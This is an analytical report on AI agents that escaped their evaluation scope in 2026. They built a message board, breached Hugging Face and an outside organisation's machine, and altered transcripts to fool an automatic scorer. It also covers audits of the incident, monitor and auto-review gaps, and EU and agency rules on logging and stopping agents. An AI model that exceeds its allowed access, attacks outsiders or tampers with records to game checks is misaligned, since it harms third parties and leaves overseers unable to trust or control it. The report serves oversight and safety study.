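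The dates in this table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. METR's investigators had no mandate to check it, but OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the report's key findings. The "store" is the internal software store that agents had turned into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What there was to see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
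| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to the store and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agent traffic knocked out the store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator powers over it | Took the store offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
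| July 6–7 | A rebuilt store came online without the old messages | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Agents built a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
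| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |

The rebuild on July 6 erased the message board from the working system. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance at the time. The staff who answered the June 27 alert had seen it, but that information did not reach the leaders before the evaluations restarted. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

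The July 19 alert concerned a different attack, in which agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI's monitoring therefore never caught the attack on Hugging Face, and responders discovered the connection while investigating the other attack.

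In the five and a half hours before the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm.

### Recording, noticing, interpreting and acting

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These two failures need different remedies, and OpenAI's records contain examples of at least four kinds of failure.

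The records were incomplete. Many of the agents used one shared credential for the store, so a log that identified users by credential would have shown them as a single user. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those from moments when an agent checked a clock. Restarts of the agents' machines also erased the record of an estimated 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. These gaps slowed the investigation, but they probably don't explain why OpenAI missed the attack, because agents plainly stated in the surviving transcripts that they were exceeding their scope.

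Nobody noticed those statements at the time. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal coding agents, not on research tests. It has since extended them, and claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of agents would produce 200 false alarms in one batch of tests with 20,000 agents.

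The responders in early July had good evidence but seem to have read it too narrowly. They found flaws in the store's software, blocked the vulnerable routes and told its developer. These were sensible steps, but the responders treated the incident as a software fault. The agents were still ready to look for another way out, and within days they had found new flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

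On June 27, staff knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert. Both measures apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to the people in charge, so that a test halts if they are unsure or do not respond. Under the 30-minute rule, the June evaluation should have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

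### The claim about production guardrails

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. It had left them off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The evidence for this claim differs for each safeguard.

One is a filter that blocks dangerous cybersecurity work. OpenAI says it would have flagged the high-risk output from these tests as unsafe. METR did not investigate this, but also thought the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, every agent's task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so a filter that flags hacking would also have flagged the agents that kept to their assigned target. Flagging the output therefore wouldn't show that the filter can distinguish an authorised test from an attack on an outsider.

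The second safeguard, the instructions and software around the model, greatly reduced attacks in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. It makes attacks less likely but doesn't detect them, so this result supports a somewhat different claim.

The third, called auto-review, is a form of peer review. Another model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI tested this on runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested, what "most" means or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped.

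Catching most dangerous actions would have been enough to raise the alarm, but not to prevent the attack. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, its errors are independent, and 50 agents each try one. It will almost certainly flag some of them, but there is a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) that at least one gets through. One success was enough, because hundreds of other agents on the message board could then copy it. Auto-review would therefore have had to trigger a halt of the whole batch after the first few flags, as well as block the individual calls.

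### Transcripts that agents had altered

METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. An altered tool call is a record of a command and its result that doesn't match what really happened. All the cases METR saw were small, obvious tests, such as replacing the true output with a marker word.

The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. METR found no case where an agent's reasoning about altering its transcript mentioned deceiving a person. But an altered transcript would still mislead an investigator who read it later.

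The true number is probably higher than 96. METR used a model to search for alterations, and the search missed some, including one by the agent that founded the message board. An earlier search for deception in general had found none of them. A larger and subtler forgery would also be harder to find. METR doubts that any occurred because it would expect to see moderately ambitious attempts as well, and it saw only simple tests. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that moderately ambitious attempts would leave traces.

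In a report published at the same time, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR says the alterations appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The disagreement matters because OpenAI now relies on its monitors to detect the next incident.

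### Which records held up

| Record | How well it held up | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tool calls | Agents altered some in at least 96 transcripts | The recording relied on machines that agents had partly taken over |
| Earlier entries in transcripts | METR saw no successful change up to July 13 | A separate system kept them, and agents could edit only local logs |
| Agents' private reasoning | METR found no sign of tampering | Agents did not expect the scorer to read it |
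| Messages on the board | Some agents tried to delete or edit entries, apparently without success | Agents had little reason to remove them |
| Hugging Face's own findings | They matched OpenAI's on credentials, a server name and an outside storage account | A different company had gathered them |

Two of these records were less secure than the results suggest. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had already held administrator powers over the store. They could probably have changed old messages, though METR saw no sign that they did.

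The agents' reasoning remained intact because they had no incentive to falsify it, but that could change. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. If developers began to penalise models for what monitors find in their reasoning, the models might learn to leave things out. Even without such penalties, reasoning can be incomplete, as it was in the Check Point experiment.

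OpenAI's evidence was strongest where it could compare its records with another company's. It confirmed its agents' role by matching credentials in the agents' files with ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

### The METR and Redwood investigation as an audit

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their two main records were a copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts.

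At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

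OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Using one record to audit another made a large difference here. After the first visit, METR had offered to proceed with the smaller set as long as it could state the limits, and OpenAI initially accepted. The investigators found the altered tool calls only on the third visit. If the audit had finished on the original schedule, it would have covered a minority of the evidence and missed the falsified records.

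The investigators could not read all of this themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable" and expects that some of their errors remain in its findings.

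The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysing agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

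The auditors examined the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, although it would also have needed access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts. METR defends using AI at all on the grounds that nobody could have done the work in the time available without it.

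### Who set the terms

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that companies under examination still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish. All three points apply to this investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards of May and the attack on its infrastructure after July 13. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30.

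METR answers that it took no payment apart from the credits, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its claims.

Readers have to trust METR about the redactions, and its candour about the pressure gives them some reason to. The limits on scope are a more serious problem, because METR's assurance covers only the questions it could ask. June 27 falls within the dates covered, but the agreed questions did not include whether the responders that day should have stopped the evaluation, so the only detailed account of that decision is OpenAI's.

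Shortly before this investigation began, METR had described what it would want from a full one. According to The Decoder, it would take weeks or months and include running every model involved, searching the training data and interviewing staff. METR got the interviews and eventually most of the transcripts. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so METR could not run it. METR also did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

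### What a search of 141,000 transcripts missed

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic scanned 141,000 old evaluation transcripts and found three cases where its models had attacked real systems. It used agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January.

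The missing transcripts suggest that the search was incomplete. A list of every test machine that had contacted the internet, taken from network logs, could have shown that some transcripts were missing. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not have helped if the search never reached the right files.

If each of the four incidents occupied one transcript, a random spot check of 1,000 transcripts would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them. METR's credits came to roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining all 141,000 of Anthropic's transcripts as closely would have cost about $43 million, though most were probably much shorter than the ones METR examined.

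In the fourth incident, the agent also tried to stop and couldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking part in a hacking exercise and accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and used a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model then left the test environment, found a password for an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and went on collecting credentials until its budget ran out.

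A broken stop command doesn't justify an agent attacking a stranger's computer, and Anthropic calls the incidents serious. But the company had evidently given this agent a way to halt, and nobody had made sure it worked. The failed command was also a warning that a monitor could have caught immediately. When an agent tries to stop and fails, the system should treat the failure as an emergency and stop the agent externally.

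Outsiders have found activity that the companies had not disclosed. ITPro cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's. OpenAI replied that it was still conducting its review, was prioritizing the most harmful cases, and had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

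### One hour and twelve weeks

In a much shorter incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, unusual network traffic led to containment within an hour. OpenAI's alert of June 27 also came from network activity, but its agents kept running. The different outcomes suggest that the response mattered at least as much as the detection method. Network traffic is useful evidence because the agent doesn't write the record of it, but it reveals little about what the agent was trying to do.

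Containing an agent doesn't inform the people it has affected. In Australia, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The government didn't know there was anything to investigate until it learned of the access on September 10, twelve weeks later. The dates don't show whether the access went unnoticed for most of that time or somebody knew and delayed telling the government.

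OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but Hugging Face had discovered the break-in by itself, which a smaller organisation might not have done. OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was preparing a framework.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give permanent outside "embedded evaluators" access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in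 the conclusion. Still, OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a pre-release test would not have examined it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

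Anthropic says that evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Accenture is the hardest case under that standard. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. An auditor that could lose a valuable partnership by publishing bad news has an incentive not to publish it.

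OpenAI later signed agreements, on November 16, with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He hopes it will be a step towards that promise rather than a retreat from it.

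The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell argues that METR's six people cannot audit a whole AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The July investigation partly supports him, because three people with $400,000 of computing still left some of their own searches unread.

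A small team can do more if it tests specific statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the result. One good candidate is OpenAI's statement that its current monitors would have raised the alarm a day early. An evaluator could run the monitors on the July transcripts mixed with ordinary ones, then count the hits and false alarms. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. OpenAI's own staff had the relevant finding on June 27, and the evaluation continued.

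Evaluators depend on employees' willingness to talk to them, as METR did in July. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

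## What law, official guidance and surveys say

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily and largely on their own terms. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, will require makers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs and provide a way to stop the system. These duties have not started yet. Government agencies have published more detailed advice about agents, but it is voluntary. There is much less evidence of what companies actually do.

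### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Under the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A company that builds bookkeeping agents for its own use would therefore be both provider and deployer.

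A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people remotely from biometric data (Annex III), or because of the type of product it belongs to (Annex I). The main duties start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. These dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

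| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | Lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification |
| 14 | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Enable people to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
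| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system may present a risk as the Act defines it | Only logs under its control |

The oversight rules in Article 14 are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk. The article still shows what oversight lawmakers thought a dangerous system needs.

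Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant to those purposes. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, and it doesn't specifically require them to record the exact text of a delegated instruction.

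Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, but it dated from January. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. The Act calls for a longer period if the system's purpose makes one appropriate, but the provider or deployer has to decide that before it knows what will go wrong.

The stop procedure in the European Commission's *Article 14* is for people to use. The article does not require the agent to refuse an instruction. It also does not define "safe state", so a provider still has to decide where the safe checkpoints are.

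Recital 75 in the Act's preamble, as quoted on DATUREX's *Recital 75* page, comes closer to describing an agent that halts by itself. Its examples of technical solutions include "fail-safe plans", mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. A payment to an unlisted account could cross such a boundary. But a recital explains the law without creating a duty, and this one mentions fail-safe plans only as something a provider might use. The binding rules on robustness and cybersecurity are in Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in that article.

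The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version before the July 2026 amendments, also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. OpenAI's response to its June alert shows why those people need authority.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer in one case. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it, so an AI agent could not serve as the second reviewer. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

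### Is a subordinate agent covered?

Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't mention controllers, subordinate agents or delegated instructions. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Both the payment agent on its own and the whole group of bookkeeping agents fit this definition. Whether the duties apply to a subordinate agent therefore depends mostly on who supplies it and for what purpose.

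The argument that these rules cover subordinate agents is strongest when one provider sells the whole group. Suppose a company sells a system that identifies people from camera footage. A controller sends each image to a subordinate agent, which searches a database. A log of the controller alone might omit the database and the matching image, both of which Article 12 requires the log to record. If the stop button halted the controller while the subordinate kept searching, the system would not have come to a halt.

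The duties are less clear when the subordinate agent comes from another firm. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A firm that sells a general image-search agent, and never mentions identifying people, can therefore argue that its product isn't high-risk. The company that built the agent into an identification system would then presumably have the duties for the whole system. But that company only has to keep logs under its own control, and the search agent's logs may be on the other firm's servers, in which case neither company would clearly have to keep them.

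Under the Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A controller could make such a change by creating a new subordinate agent while it runs, for example one with the power to move money. A careful provider would describe in the assessment which agents the controller may create and what permissions they can have.

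Regulators or courts may disagree with this reading of the definitions. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on May 19, 2026 to help companies and authorities decide which systems are high-risk.

### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and Britain, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They released it on May 1, according to CISA (2026), one of the American agencies.

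The agencies' broadest and strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A company that followed this literally would let its agents read and sort invoices but have a person make the payments. The agencies also give advice on high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

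They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and keys. The operator should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Separate keys would have avoided the shared-credential problem at OpenAI.

The agencies want operators to check an agent's authority at every request, not just at startup, and to issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions. The agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. These limits resemble the shrinking permissions that researchers have proposed, but the agencies don't specify a token format.

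The agencies advise that, by default, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when the situation is uncertain. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps working in part after some functions fail. These two rules can conflict if the payment agent loses its connection to the supplier list. Under the first, it would probably halt, but under the second, it might go on paying suppliers it checked yesterday. The agencies don't say which rule takes priority. For payments, halting is safer, because the agent would otherwise be relying on old approvals.

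A separate recommendation is that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, such as every payment to a new account. That way, the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can roll it back to behaviour they know to be good. Rolling back the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent, so the agencies also advise operators to classify actions by how reversible they are, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

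### Logs that look legitimate

The agencies recommend unified audit logs of every interaction between agents, and isolation that prevents agents from writing to the logs. Several independent monitoring systems should compare agents' reports with system logs. A person should approve any log deletion before it takes effect.

One of their invented scenarios illustrates the rule on deletion. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that checked the second request separately could have refused it and still installed the update.

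Their warning about legitimate-looking logs comes from a scenario much like the bookkeeping system. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent relies on and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log records each action as the trusted agent's own.

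The chain of grants that the agencies recommend would help a reviewer find the fraud, because the chain for a payment that began with a compromised tool should have no authorised person at its start.

The agencies also concede that complete logs can be too large and repetitive to review easily. They propose combining human review with automated analysis and storage-efficient logging, but they don't specify what a company may safely leave out.

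The agencies also support peer review by agents. They say a second agent should check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. Several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve those with high stakes. But the agencies don't recommend that the reviewing agents use different models, so a company could follow the advice with copies of the same model.

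### When agents belong to different organisations

The agencies write mainly for an organisation that controls its own agents, while the Australian government report by Reid and colleagues starts from the possibility that the organisation lacks that control. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the report for the industry department, and its contents don't commit the government to any policy. The report sorts systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

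In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted. The third, open environments, has no central authority, and an agent may interact with others whose owners it can't identify. The table applies these tiers to the bookkeeping system.

| Tier | Example | Logs | Halting |
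|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | All four agents belong to the company | The company can require one record of the whole chain | The company can stop every agent |
| Federated | The payment agent deals with a supplier's agent on a shared platform | Each side has its own records, and the rules decide what it must share | Each side can stop its own agents, and the rules decide whether the other side must stop too |
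| Open | An unknown agent emails an invoice | The company has only its own side of the exchange | The company can only stop its own agents and block the stranger |

Even in the first tier, stopping the controller may not be enough, because any agents it has started can keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which a controller tells its subordinates to stop as it shuts down. As a backup, each subordinate should have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once.

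The backup matters because a hijacked or crashed controller may never send the signal. The company could also have a separate program revoke the permissions of every agent in the chain, ending with the permissions for record-keeping.

None of this works between companies without an agreement. If the payment agent finds an error while dealing with a supplier's agent, the company can halt its own side, but the supplier's agent may already have shipped the goods. The two companies need to agree in advance on who can call a halt, how quickly the other side must respond, what happens to a half-finished deal, how long each keeps its logs and when the other may see them. In the federated tier, a contract or the platform's terms can settle this, but in an open environment there may be nobody to make an agreement with.

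Companies don't always want to share full records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the banking network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. That could help banks notice a suspicious account, but an investigator explaining a particular payment would still need the underlying records from each bank.

A company can also leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes tier when one of them starts using an agent to reply. The bookkeeping system reads emailed bills, so this could happen whenever a supplier changes its software. Reid and colleagues also count a division or even a team as an organisation if it has its own authority or interests, so a single large company may need such agreements between departments.

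### Which recommendations rest on evidence

The six agencies cite no studies for their individual recommendations. Their scenarios are invented, and most of their references are to other guidance, standards and lists of known threats. The recommendations are expert judgment, though much of that judgment applies decades-old security principles. The agencies acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Minor changes in wording can change the results of existing agent tests, which only partly capture real conditions, and the agencies think this makes reliable validation nearly impossible.

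Reid and colleagues cite more research, but it supports some recommendations much better than others.

| Recommendation | Support that Reid and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Use structured forms for hand-overs between agents | One study traced about a third of failures to poor coordination between agents; another found that later agents corrected few early errors |
| Use different models for agents that check one another | Kim and colleagues' measurements of shared errors |
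| Limit how much work each human reviewer gets | Research on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much |
| Log the whole chain of agents | AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, makes this mandatory |
| Shut down subordinates with their controller | An earlier paper of recommended practices |
| Put time limits on agents | No source |

The research in the first three rows mostly shows that a problem exists, and gives less evidence that the recommended remedy fixes it. If poor coordination causes a third of failures, structured forms could prevent at most that third, and they would prevent all of it only if every one of those failures came from missing information that a form would have captured. A form would catch a missing account number, but not a quotation that the controller had mistaken for an invoice.

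The lack of studies is no reason to doubt the last two recommendations, since an agent with a time limit will eventually stop. Practical questions remain, such as how often the limit interrupts legitimate work and whether the agent stops at a safe point, but a company can test these on its own system.

### What companies do in practice

Reid and colleagues also describe industry practice as of mid-2026, based on conversations with people in industry. They name ten people they consulted, and the organisations covered include online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. The sample was small and not random, and people willing to discuss governance may well come from companies that take it more seriously than most.

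They found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools start several worker agents under a controller. Companies mostly used agents internally, for work that a person or a program could check afterwards. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits, such as having to refuse to answer when they found no relevant source.

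Some of these customer systems do pass work between agents, typically from one that sorts requests to a specialist. The sorting agent hands over the entire original context, sometimes with a structured form. Unlike the payment agent, the specialist can then check its instruction against the original request, but it is also exposed to any text planted in that context.

Many of the more ambitious systems never get past the experimental stage. Risk assessors are used to approving a list of planned activities, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's scope until the old method works. The limits on these agents seem to come more from the approval process than from any ability to refuse.

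The conversations yielded no figures on how many companies have a documented stop function, keep logs of their agents' actions or pay for outside testing. Public databases of AI incidents can't supply these figures either. Reid and colleagues point out that the databases record harm only once it becomes public, while companies keep quiet about most of the failures they find internally. A subordinate agent that correctly refuses a fraudulent payment causes no harm and would never appear in the databases, so nobody can use them to calculate how often refusals succeed.

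A survey could ask companies when they last tested their stop function, whether it reached every subordinate agent and what state it left the work in. These questions would be more useful than asking whether a company has a stop function, because the agent in Anthropic's fourth incident had an abort command and it failed.

Reid and colleagues recommend a test that would provide some of these answers. The company sends malformed messages, contradictory results and corrupted outputs through the complete system, makes some subordinate agents unavailable, and measures whether the system contains the fault, spreads it or recovers. For the bookkeeping system, the test could include a payment instruction with a missing account number and a controller that shuts down halfway through a batch. The company would then count the payments that went out anyway and the agents still running an hour later.
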